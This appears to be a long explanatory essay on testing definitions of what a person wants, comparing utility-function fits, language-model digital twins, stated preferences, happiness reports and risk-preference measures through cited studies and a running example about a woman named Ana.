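*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) tested people's utility functions on choices that had not been used to fit them. The 26 participants compared pairs of outcomes for the whole US heart allocation system, described by six measures such as life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart travels. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person. It assumed a linear utility function, which multiplies each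 measure by a weight and adds up the results. Each participant then answered ten more random comparisons for the test.

The fitted functions agreed with 75.8% of these answers on average, compared with about half for a coin flip. Participants could also answer "too close to call", which a linear function almost never matches exactly. Excluding the 12 such answers raised the average to 80.0%.

The researchers then allowed for near-ties. With a tolerance of 0.1, a wrong prediction counts as right if the function's utilities for the two outcomes differ by no more than 0.1. Accuracy rose to 83.3% with a tolerance of 0.05 and 91.2% with 0.1, which suggests that most mistakes were on close calls, where people themselves waver. But tolerance also raises the score of a bad function. If half of the pairs were within 0.1 of each other, coin flips would score 75%, so 91.2% should be compared with that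 instead of 50%. The ten comparisons were all new, so they also don't show how often participants would have contradicted themselves.

Language models did not predict answers better than the linear functions did. For the 13 participants who had explained their answers in words, the linear functions were right 82.3% of the time. Models that read the answers and explanations were right at most 73.1% of the time, or 79.2% when they also received the fitted function. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is about four answers out of 130, too few to show that a linear function is the better description. The result is still some evidence that the explanations contained little information that the weights had missed.

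Zilberstein and colleagues then average the weights and design an allocation policy that reaches 95% of the best achievable utility, compared with 66% for the current policy. Both percentages are calculated with the fitted function, so they are not evidence that the function is accurate.

A more basic worry is that the test questions look like the questions used for fitting. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models people who answer a robot's questions while attending to only some features of each option, so that ignored features don't affect the answer. A participant who found six rows of figures too many and looked only at life years and survival would do so in all fifty questions. The function would predict those answers well but give no weight to disadvantaged patients, even if the participant cared about them a great deal.

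### Simulating individuals

Some researchers predict people's answers without fitting a utility function. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer surveys as each person would. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the original result was 85% accuracy on a large social survey, against about 70% for simulations given only a person's demographics. The 85% was relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

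A later revision of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures:

| Method | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
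| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation's score of 72.8 is 92% of the retest's 79.5, but always predicting the most common answer, regardless of who is being asked, gets 75% by the same method. Under the completeness formula, with the most common answer as the naive rule and the retest as the ceiling, the simulation is about 67% complete, and the simulation from demographics is only 5% complete.

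The simulations did worse where the participants' choices had real consequences. In five economic games played for money, their average error was 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). When participants were retested, their own average error was 0.21. The interviews made no difference, and the simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choice that earns the most money. This is the more worrying half of the study for someone testing a utility definition, because a simulation can apparently learn what people say about politics and religion without learning how they will divide money.

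In 2025 Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a set of over 500 answers from each of 2,058 people. Language-model "digital twins" built from it predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers on a retest. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that, across 12 experiments, such twins mostly failed to pick out the individuals who differ from the average. In one experiment, the twins closely reproduced the average effect of rewording a question, but the correlation between their departures from the average and those of the real people was near zero. In the experiment with the highest correlation (0.26), the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Newer models and fuller descriptions of the person helped, but not consistently.

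*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same for personality: models' predictions often stayed close to what they would predict for anybody, and a low average error did not show that they had learned about the individual. Ana's investigator should therefore add a row to the table of log losses for a rule that predicts the evenings of a typical person of her age. If definition A doesn't predict better than that rule, it may describe people in general and nothing particular to Ana. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports accuracy and two correlations, one across people on the same task and another, more relevant here, across a single person's answers.

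### What a prediction can refute

A failed prediction counts against the utility function and the choice model together, without showing which is wrong. B's log loss of 1.55 on choices in the moment refutes the claim that B's utilities plus random noise account for everything Ana does. A defender of B can keep the utilities and change the choice model by adding that a phone within reach pulls on Ana without making her want it more. If the pull is equivalent to 2.2 points of utility, B predicts the phone on 50% of evenings, friends on 33% and work on 17%. Its log loss then falls to 1.03, the same as A's to two decimal places.

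A's defender can do the same in reverse. Suppose guilt takes 2.2 points off the phone whenever Ana plans ahead, although she wants it as much as ever. A then predicts her plans with a log loss of 0.91, against 0.90 for B. The two amended accounts predict all 200 evenings almost equally well, but Ana wants the phone most under one and least under the other. An account can therefore predict her choices perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants, as the reversed account of Ana already showed.

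The investigator can test the amendments. If having a phone within reach tempts Ana, she should pick it much less often when it is in another room. If guilt distorts her plans, they should include more phone evenings when she is sure that nobody will see them. If either prediction fails, so does the explanation behind it. If both succeed, the investigator knows more about what influences Ana's choices, but a defender of A can still say that her wants change with where the phone is, and a defender of B can still say that she plans more honestly when somebody is watching.

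## Compare the result with what the person says

The investigator cannot choose between the amended versions of A and B from Ana's 200 evenings, so he asks her, and she says that she prefers evenings with friends to evenings on her phone. This stated preference (one that a person reports when asked) fits B and contradicts A. How much it should count against A depends on which question she was answering and on whether people's answers to such questions usually match what they do.

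### Questions that test the numbers

A ranking is the easiest thing to ask for. If Ana ranks friends first, work second and the phone last, there are three pairs to compare. B orders all three as she does, while A matches her only in putting friends over work. But a random ranking would match hers completely one time in six, so a full match is weak evidence for B and no evidence for the size of the gaps between B's utilities.

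Trade-off questions test the gaps between utilities. The investigator offers Ana a choice between a certain evening of work and a lottery between friends and the phone, and asks what chance of friends would make the two equally attractive. Under B, work lies 61% of the way from the phone to friends (1.10/1.79), so she should say about 61%. If she says 30%, B has the right order but the wrong spacing. Under A, she should prefer the lottery whatever the chance, because both prizes are better than work. Her answer may be off, though, because people can misweigh chances, as the students who valued lotteries did.

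Asking what someone would pay avoids the need for lotteries. Ana might say she would pay €10 to turn an evening on the phone into one with friends, and €6 to turn it into an evening of finished work. The ratio is 60%, close to B's 61%. This comparison assumes that she values small sums in proportion to their size. A common worry about such answers is hypothetical bias, the tendency to name larger sums when nobody will collect the money. Uneven exaggeration is a bigger problem for this test than exaggeration in general. If Ana doubles both amounts, the ratio stays the same and B still passes. If she doubles only the sum for friends, to seem nicer, the ratio falls to 30%.

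Researchers who want weights for several features use a discrete choice experiment. *The effect of out-of-pocket costs and financial rewards*, a study of lifestyle programmes, describes the steps. Researchers describe an option by its attributes, such as cost, give each attribute levels (75 or 100 euros, for example), and combine the levels into scenarios. Respondents repeatedly choose between two or more scenarios, and the researchers estimate from these choices how much each attribute matters. For Ana the attributes could be company, effort and bedtime.

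*Location, location, location*, a study of how young adults in the UK wanted to receive COVID-19 vaccines, traces the method to random utility theory, in which each choice has a systematic part and a random part. A and B both rely on noisy-rational choice, the usual version of this theory. An error in the choice model can therefore distort the stated weights and the inferred utilities in the same way, so the two could agree even if both were wrong.

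### Whether answers match behaviour

*Location, location, location* says choice experiments have robust external validity, meaning that their results hold up outside the survey, and cites studies in which they accurately predicted medical treatment and vaccination. *The impact of health vs. non-health goals on individuals' lifestyle program choices* is more cautious. Its respondents had to pick one of the hypothetical programmes offered, and it leaves a check against real behaviour to future research. It also suggests adding the option of joining neither programme, which matters a great deal for predicting how many people will join.

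An investigator should report the accuracy of such predictions separately for people who joined and people who didn't, because overall accuracy can hide a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 people join a programme, and that their survey answers had predicted that 45 of the joiners and 35 of the others would join. The answers are right for 60 people, but they identify 90% of the joiners and only 30% of the others, so they mostly reflect people's readiness to say yes.

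Ana's statement looks similar when the investigator treats it as a prediction. "I prefer friends" implies that she will choose friends every evening, which is right for 30 of the 100 choices she made in the moment and 60 of the 100 she made a day ahead. If such statements predicted vaccination well, that would be only modest support for trusting hers here, because people usually arrange a vaccination in advance and don't have a more tempting alternative at hand when the time comes.

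### Choosing and expecting to be happy

"Prefer" is a loose word, and Ana may have been telling the investigator which evenings make her happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether that is the same as saying what one would choose. They gave 2,699 people (patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University) hypothetical choices drawn from 13 scenarios, such as a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep against one paying $140,000 with 6 hours. They asked which option people thought they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. On average the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Here are four of the scenarios:

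| Scenario | Same answer to both | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income (Denver) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Friends or income (Denver) | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Socialising or sleep (students) | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |

If both questions measured the same thing and people only made occasional mistakes, mismatches would be about equally common in both directions, as they are for the fruit. For sleep and income, they are twelve times as common in one direction as in the other. One question could also be noisier than the other, which would pull its answers towards an even split. But in Denver, the choices were closer to even in some scenarios and the happiness answers were closer in others, so a constant difference in noise can't explain the pattern.

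Asking the same person which option they would choose and which would make them happier seems to exaggerate the gap between the answers, perhaps because it draws attention to the contrast. When Benjamin and colleagues put the two questions to different people, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

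Wherever one option offered more money, people said they would choose it more often than they said it would make them happier. The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness was by far the best predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped predict it. This could be a reason to doubt any definition that equates what Ana wants with what she expects to enjoy, though the study compared stated choices with predicted happiness and did not observe anyone choosing a job.

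Benjamin and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, the same team's next study, used a real decision. American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a matching system assigns them places in a way that gives them almost no reason to misreport their order. Shortly after the deadline, 561 students reported their top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 on expected happiness, life satisfaction and a "ladder" running from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated features of each programme, nine in all. The researchers then estimated how much weight the students gave to each feature when they ranked the programmes, and how much weight the same features had in their expected well-being. In this table 1 is the average weight of the nine features:

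| Feature | Students' ranking | Expected happiness | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

No feature changed sign, but the weights often differed by a factor of two or more. Even for the ladder, which came closest to the students' rankings, the median error was 63%. Yet when programmes were compared in pairs, the preferred one had a higher ladder rating in 65% of pairs, an equal rating in 18% and a lower one in 17%. Excluding ties, the ladder ratings matched the students' preferences 80% of the time.

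These results are compatible because many comparisons are easy. If programme X has more prestige and a better social life than Y, and they are otherwise equal, every set of positive weights favours X. But if X has 20 more points of prestige and Y has 20 more points of social life, the weights from the rankings favour X and the happiness weights favour Y. The ladder was right for about 78% of untied pairs when it compared first and second choices, and about 90% when it compared first and fourth. High agreement on rankings is therefore weak evidence that the utilities are right, and an investigator should ask Ana about close comparisons in which each option is better in some way.

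Even 80% is probably too high, because the students rated their expected well-being after reporting their rankings, and some may have adjusted the ratings to fit. Seventeen percent of the students said that the list they had submitted was not their "true preference order", and many of their explanations concerned family or location. Using the order they called true instead did not close the gap between ranking and expected well-being. But neither list was clearly a mistake. A student who puts a hospital near her husband's job first may want to live there, all things considered, and still say that she would rather be elsewhere.

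A systematic gap of this kind shows that the two questions measure different things, but not which one measures what the person wants. Christopher Hsee and others have interpreted such gaps as mistakes in choosing. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index* raises the other possibility, that researchers misinterpret what people want. Among the students in the 2012 study, only 7% called such reversals a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret them. This somewhat favours the second possibility, although people tend to defend their own answers. Benjamin and colleagues leave open which question, if any, best reveals a person's preferences.

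### When Ana's words and evenings disagree

If Ana's statement doesn't match A, either one may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to treat such a statement. An investigator can treat it as one more piece of behaviour, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The second approach makes it hard to explain how the statement could be false. The first is more useful for testing, because it implies that changing the conditions should change a faulty statement.

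The investigator should start by asking Ana the same question several times, to find out how much her answers vary when nothing has changed. Stability is possible for a decision that someone has thought hard about. Of 131 medical students who answered again about two weeks later, only two gave a conflicting ranking, though their ratings of the programmes' features were less steady. After that, the investigator can change one condition at a time:

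| Possible fault in the answer | What the investigator changes | What should happen if the fault is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wants to seem sociable | She answers a computer, and nobody she knows will see the result | She names the phone more often |
| Talk costs nothing | One answer in ten, drawn at random, takes effect | She names the phone more often |
| The wording steers her | The investigator asks about "scrolling" one day and "resting with your phone" another, and reverses the order of the options | Her answer follows the wording |
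| She misjudges the evenings | She spends two weeks seeing friends and two weeks on the phone, then answers again | Her answer moves and stays there |
| She makes up a preference on the spot | The investigator asks the same question a month later | Her answer changes without any pattern |

In the 2012 study, aspects of life counted for more when they came earlier in the list. If a person makes up a preference on the spot, their statement and the definition can disagree without either being wrong. According to the encyclopedia, some incomplete preferences can be completed in only one way, which reflection might reveal, while others could be completed in several. If Ana's could be completed in several ways, her first answer may settle a preference that was open until then.

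If the investigator raises the stakes by having Ana's noon answer take effect that evening, she is making a plan, and B is based on plans. The investigator would then be testing whether her words match her plans, and a match would be little evidence about A. The investigator therefore has to raise the stakes in the evening as well. Even then, a switch to the phone would not prove that her earlier answer failed to reflect what she wants. Benjamin and colleagues point out that self-reports may reveal preferences better than real choices do when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts the choices.

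Asking after experience has a different problem, because the experience may change what the person wants. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in the UK and the US to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. People may come to value what they have, know more about what it is worth, or have it because they already valued it. If Ana prefers friends more strongly after two weeks of seeing them, she may have learned what those evenings are like, or the evenings may have changed what she wants.

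Before running all these checks, the investigator should ask Ana three questions about tonight: which evening would make her happier, which she would choose, and which she would want herself to choose. The third question comes from the 2012 study, where people's answers to it differed from the choice they expected to make in 28% of cases. Suppose Ana says that the evening with friends would make her happier, that she would choose the phone, and that she would want herself to choose friends. Her second answer then matches A's prediction of what she will do. The remaining conflict with A is about whether what she does in the moment is what she wants, and no correction for hypothetical bias will remove it.

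The time of the question matters most for Ana, because A and B differ only in when she chooses. Suppose the investigator asks her which evening she wants, 20 times at noon and 20 times at nine in the evening with the phone in her hand. If she says friends 18 times at noon and 7 times at nine, her answers follow the same pattern as her choices and don't help us decide between A and B. If she says friends 18 times at each hour but keeps scrolling, the result counts more against A. A defender of A has to explain why she misreports what she wants while she is doing it, whereas a defender of B can point to the pull of the phone. She might say friends out of guilt, but then her answers should change in private. If they don't, the defender of A can still say that she feels guilty when she is alone.

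## Compare methods that work independently

Ana's words at noon and the plans she makes a day ahead both put friends first, as definition B does. They may not be independent evidence for B, because a wish to seem sociable, or greater resolve at noon than at nine in the evening, could have produced both. A second method is useful only to the extent that it could have given a different result from the first if the definition were wrong.

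### What agreement is worth

Suppose the investigator gives B a 20% chance of being right, then asks Ana's sister which evenings Ana looks forward to. Suppose also that the sister's account would agree with B 90% of the time if B is right and 30% of the time if B is wrong. Agreement is three times as likely if B is right, so it triples the odds on B from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the probability that B is right from 20% to about 43%.

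Agreement from a second method with the same two percentages and independent errors would triple the odds again, to 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. If the second method makes exactly the same errors as the first, it is certain to agree, so the probability stays at 0.43.

| Results | Probability that B is right |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.20 |
| One method agrees | 0.43 |
| Two agree, and the second always repeats the first | 0.43 |
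| Two agree, and the second repeats the first half the time | 0.52 |
| Two independent methods agree | 0.69 |
| Three independent methods agree | 0.87 |
| Of two independent methods, one agrees and one does not | 0.10 |

The last row is below the starting point because a correct definition would rarely fail such a test. One clear disagreement outweighs one agreement.

Two methods are independent in the sense needed here if, when B is wrong, a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. Good methods will still tend to agree, because both respond to what Ana wants, and that agreement is harmless. But if Ana tells her sister the same flattering story that she tells the investigator, the sister's account adds little evidence.

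The 30% rate at which each method agrees with a wrong definition matters as much as the methods' independence. If that rate were 80%, two independent agreements would raise the probability that the definition is right only from 0.20 to 0.24. Methods that infer wants from choices would agree equally well with the ordinary and the reversed account of Ana, so no number of them would change the relative odds of those two accounts.

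### Several traits, several methods

Nobody knows the true percentages for Ana, but psychologists have a design that at least shows how much of the agreement between measures comes from the method. Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it. A questionnaire score, for example, depends partly on what the questions are about and partly on how the person fills in questionnaires. To separate the two, an investigator has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the scores.

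Their made-up example has three traits, A, B and C (no relation to Ana's definitions), and three methods. Trait A measured by the first method correlates at 0.57 with trait A measured by the second. It correlates at 0.51 with trait B measured by the same method, and at 0.22 with trait B measured by the other method. Campbell and Fiske ask for four things:

1. The correlation between two methods of measuring one trait (0.57) should be well above zero.
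2. It should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by different methods (0.22).
3. It should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method (0.51).
4. The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

The first is convergent evidence and the other three are discriminant evidence. Both comparisons involve the same traits, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.22 shows the effect of the method.

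Real measures often fail this comparison. In a 1930s experiment on rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured by how much the rats ran in an activity wheel. That is about as high as each measure's correlation with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92), so wheel running barely distinguished hunger from thirst. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. Another classic failure is a test of "social intelligence" with three kinds of subtest. The subtests correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the same kind of subtest in an ordinary test of mental alertness. There was little sign that the new test measured anything the ordinary test didn't.

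The design suits the dispute over whether guilt distorts Ana's plans. A's defender says it does, so that B partly measures what Ana thinks other people would approve of. Suppose the investigator extends B to twenty ways of spending an evening and asks Ana's sister to rate each one twice, for how much Ana wants it and for how much Ana's friends would admire it. If B's utilities correlate at 0.45 with the first rating and 0.60 with the second, B looks more like a measure of approval than of wanting, though the 0.45 alone would have seemed to support B. With twenty activities, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, so this gap would be only weak evidence.

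Campbell and Fiske note two limits of the design. First, discriminant evidence is never complete, because showing that B differs from a measure of approval doesn't show that it differs from a measure of conscientiousness. Second, the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose, since one tester may want to measure what another treats as a nuisance. The disagreement between A and B is therefore a failure of two methods to converge only if their testers are trying to measure the same thing.

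Marsh et al. recently extended the design, which is still widely cited. Few researchers have applied anything like it to whole utility functions. The closest large body of evidence concerns one part of a utility function, a person's willingness to take risks.

### How well measures of risk preference agree

Risk preference matters here because researchers usually use gambles to find the spacing between outcomes in a utility function, as with the traveller and Bangkok. If another way of measuring risk preference gives a different result, it also gives a different utility function.

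In the Basel-Berlin Risk Study, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day completing 39 measures. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, sort these into three groups. There were 22 self-ratings, such as how willing people are to take risks in general. Nine measures came from tasks, most of them played for money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon that may burst. The other eight asked how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. These were the average correlations:

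| | Self-ratings | Tasks | Reported habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported habits | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The tasks hardly agreed with the self-ratings or with each other. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone by their average position across the tasks, the result was close to what random rankings would have given.

Correlations show only how similarly the tasks rank people, but a utility function also needs each person's level of risk taking, and the tasks agreed no better on that. In the balloon task, no participant took more risk than someone maximising average winnings would, while in a card game 79% did. Across six of the tasks, 13% of people fell on the same side of that benchmark every time, compared with about 9% expected by chance.

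A much larger body of pooled evidence also shows weak agreement between measures of risk preference. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, collected 358 measures from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. Two measures correlated at 0.17 on average. The average was 0.41 between two self-ratings, 0.21 between two reports of habits and 0.20 between two tasks, but about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Pairs agreed better when they also concerned the same part of life, such as health or investment.

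### How much of the disagreement is noise

A noisy measure cannot correlate strongly with anything, including a perfect measure of the same trait. A measure's reliability is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, and investigators usually estimate it by giving the measure twice. If the errors in two measures are independent, the standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

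When Frey and colleagues repeated the measures on 109 people six months later, the average retest correlation was 0.68 for self-ratings and 0.46 for tasks. Putting these averages into the formula to correct roughly for noise raises the correlation between tasks from 0.08 to 0.17, and that between tasks and self-ratings from 0.06 to 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair separately. Some correlations rose a lot, but the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained.

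The same rough calculation gives a different result for the pooled panels, where Bagaïni and colleagues put reliability at only 0.25 for tasks and 0.61 for self-ratings. Corrected for noise, an observed correlation of 0.20 between tasks becomes 0.80, which would be excellent agreement. A correlation of 0.1 between tasks and self-ratings becomes about 0.26. So noise may obscure much of the agreement among tasks, but it can't account for the gap between what people do in tasks and what they say about themselves.

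The choice of tasks may explain part of the contrast between 0.80 and 0.17. The panels' tasks mostly concern investments, gambles and insurance, while the Basel-Berlin study also included the balloon task and a test of reactions to traffic situations. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between the most similar methods and validity is agreement between the most different. Agreement among several kinds of lottery question is closer to reliability. The correction can also be too large, because it assumes independent errors, and a participant who is tired that day may answer every task carelessly.

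Bagaïni and colleagues also found evidence against noise as the main explanation. Pairs of reliable measures did not agree much better than pairs of unreliable ones, and differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement. This doesn't fully rule out that explanation, because if all of a method's measures are noisy, every correlation involving them is lower, and that effect would show up as a difference between methods.

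### Which measure to believe

Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when two methods fail to converge: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. Frey and colleagues lean towards the second. They extracted a general factor, the part of each person's score that many measures have in common, which had a retest correlation of 0.85 over six months. It explained much of the variation in several self-ratings and reported habits, but little or none in the tasks. They also cite a meta-analysis on impulsivity, in which reports by people who knew the subject correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports and about 0.1 with tasks.

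That is good evidence that self-ratings are more than noise or vanity. It is weaker evidence that they measure the right thing, because the habits they agree with are also self-reported, and both depend on what people remember and believe about themselves. Frey and colleagues considered whether giving the questionnaires in one block had inflated their agreement, and replied that the tasks also came in a block and did not agree. This rules out the block as the explanation, but a person's self-image could still have shaped their answers to every questionnaire.

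Risky habits are also an imperfect measure of a person's taste for risk, as Bagaïni and colleagues note. Someone without a car has less opportunity to drive recklessly, and heavy drinking may reflect addiction more than a taste for risk. Tasks give everyone the same opportunity to take risks, but people's choices in them also depend on skill with numbers.

If the third possibility is right, there is no single attitude to risk to build into a utility function, and the distances between friends, work and the phone on Ana's scale will depend on the kind of question used to measure them. Their order could still be stable, but the claim that work lies 61% of the way from the phone to friends could be true only if the definition specified the method.

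### Correcting one method before comparing it

Sometimes an investigator knows why two methods disagree and can allow for it. Health economists measure the utility of living with an illness on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), and two of their methods often give different numbers. In a standard gamble, a patient with chronic back pain imagines a treatment that will either cure them or kill them, and gives the lowest chance of a cure at which they would take it. If the answer is 90%, the utility of living with the pain is 0.90. In a time trade-off, the patient says how many healthy years would be as good as ten years in pain. If the answer is seven, the utility is 0.70.

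The 0.90 depends on the patient treating a 90% chance as exactly that, and weighing a loss the same as a gain. Prospect theory denies both. Suppose earlier experiments with money suggest that such a patient treats a 90% chance of gaining as if it were 0.71, treats a 10% chance of losing as if it were 0.17, and feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains. Seen from life with back pain at utility u, a cure is a gain of 1 − u and death a loss of u. The patient is indifferent when

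0.71 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.17 × u

which gives u = 0.65. The refusal to accept worse odds came largely from fear of the loss, and not from being nearly content with the pain. The two methods were 0.20 apart and are now 0.05 apart.

The time trade-off needs a correction too. Someone who cares less about distant years gives up the last three of ten more readily than the first three, so an answer of seven years out of ten understates the utility. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, the 0.70 becomes about 0.75. The gap is then 0.10, twice what it was after the first correction and half what it was at the start.

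An investigator who keeps adjusting the corrections until the numbers look alike creates the agreement himself. For example, a loss weight of 1.79 instead of 2.25 would have brought the gamble's result to exactly 0.70. Agreement after correction is evidence if the weights come from other data and the investigator chose all the corrections beforehand. The corrections also make a normative assumption that fear of losses and discounting of later years are distortions. A patient may say that fear of dying on the operating table is part of what she wants to avoid, in which case the uncorrected 0.90 was nearer the truth.

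### The same pattern without any risk

Whether to remove effects such as probability weighting depends on their cause. If people treat a 10% chance as more than 10% because they like long shots, the weighting belongs in an account of their preferences, but not if they do it because the calculation is hard. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to distinguish these explanations with what amounts to a discriminant test, giving people tasks that look like lotteries but involve no risk.

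According to Data Colada, a blog where one of Oprea's critics writes, participants said how much they valued a lottery, such as a 10% chance of $25, and its "mirror", which pays 10% of $25 for certain. The mirror is worth $2.50, and anyone who does the multiplication should say so. Because its payment is certain, misjudged chances and feelings about risk should not affect how people value it. Yet average valuations of mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical. In both, people overvalued small percentages and undervalued large ones, and they showed what looks like loss aversion even where they could lose nothing. The people with the strongest patterns in mirrors also tended to have them in lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind theories of risk is mistakes people make when a valuation is complicated.

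In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is invalidation by too high a correlation. If people's valuations of lotteries correlate highly with their valuations of things that involve no risk, the lottery valuations are poor measures of attitude to risk, and a definition of curvature or a taste for long shots based on them partly measures difficulty with arithmetic.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment also titled *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, argue that participants misunderstood the mirrors. They report that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions, and that these participants drove the equivalence. The same people chose options that were worse in every respect 5 to 10 times as often as participants in previous studies. If this criticism is correct, their answers don't show how people who understood the mirrors would behave.

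Oprea responds in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the finding disappears only when the critics both drop everyone who made even one error and look at the median valuation. Among the remaining participants, the mean still shows the pattern, and so do tests that make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. He argues that the median summarises these data badly.

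The choice can make a large difference. Suppose, for example, that three quarters of participants value every mirror correctly and the rest name a random amount between $0 and $25.

| Mirror | Correct value | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $20.00 |

The mean valuations are too high for the small percentage and too low for the large one, although nobody in the example systematically makes either error. Careless answers drift towards the middle of the scale, which here has the same effect as prospect theory's weighting. The median doesn't show the effect of the careless quarter, but it also wouldn't show the effect of a quarter of participants who really did value mirrors as prospect theory predicts, which seems to be why Oprea distrusts it.

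The correlation between the two kinds of task does not settle this, because a participant who is confused by mirrors may be confused by lotteries too. A better test would use mirrors on a scale whose midpoint lies below all the correct values. Careless answers would then pull every valuation down, while the weighting Oprea describes should still push valuations of the small percentages up. The exchange published so far seems to support the claim that lottery valuations contain a large share of error better than the claim that complexity explains most of what economists have called risk preference. Even the first claim is a problem for someone measuring a utility function. If much of the error is common to all lottery questions, five consistent answers from Ana are little better evidence than one.

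### Assumptions that methods share

Methods that look different can rest on the same assumption. Before counting agreements between methods, the investigator can list what each one assumes and look for assumptions that repeat.

| Shared assumption | Methods that rely on it for Ana | A method that does without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exponential formula for noisy choice | Definitions A and B, choice experiments | Her sister's ranking of the evenings |
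| The options are phone, friends and work | Nearly everything so far | A diary in which Ana describes her evenings in her own words |
| Ana sees herself accurately | Interviews, questionnaires, reports of habits | The phone's own record of use |
| A calm moment is the right one to ask in | Day-ahead plans, questions at noon | The same questions at nine in the evening |
| She handles chances correctly | Every lottery question | Trade-offs in money or time |
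| She mostly pursues what she wants | Every method that starts from choices | Her own report, if we assume that she usually means it |

The sister's judgment doesn't depend on the formula, but it may repeat Ana's view of herself. The phone's record doesn't depend on self-report, but it still assumes that using something shows wanting it. Every method in the last column makes assumptions, so the aim is to pair two methods whose assumptions differ. Campbell and Fiske regard two clearly distinct methods as a satisfactory minimum for convergence. Where full independence is impossible, they advise varying the source of the data, the setting and the scorers.

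If the investigator has time for only one more method, the best choice is one that would probably err against the definition, if it erred. Most of the evidence for B could err towards friends, because Ana might want to look sociable. So he could message her at random moments during her evenings, asking how much she wants to be doing what she is doing. A message is a nuisance during a dinner but not during an evening spent on her phone, so this method probably errs towards the phone. Suppose it would agree with B 70% of the time if B is right and only 10% if B is wrong. If it agrees, after the sister has already agreed, the probability that B is right rises to 0.84, compared with 0.69 for a second method like the sister's.

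## Ask whether the person endorses the result

So far Ana has supplied choices, answers and ratings, and the investigator has drawn conclusions from them. He can also show her his conclusions. She endorses a utility function, or the rule behind it, if she accepts it as her own after considering it.

### A choice, a rule, a whole function

The smallest thing Ana can endorse is a single choice. If she looks back on last Tuesday's dinner and says she would make the same choice again, the investigator learns about that one evening.

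She can also endorse a rule, such as transitivity, which requires that if she prefers friends to work and work to the phone, she also prefers friends to the phone. The rule covers all her choices but hardly restricts what she wants. Of the eight ways she can answer the three questions about pairs of evenings, it excludes only the two that are circular. Definitions A and B both satisfy it, and so does the reversed account of Ana. Her endorsement would be some evidence that a ranking could describe her, but it would not favour any particular ranking.

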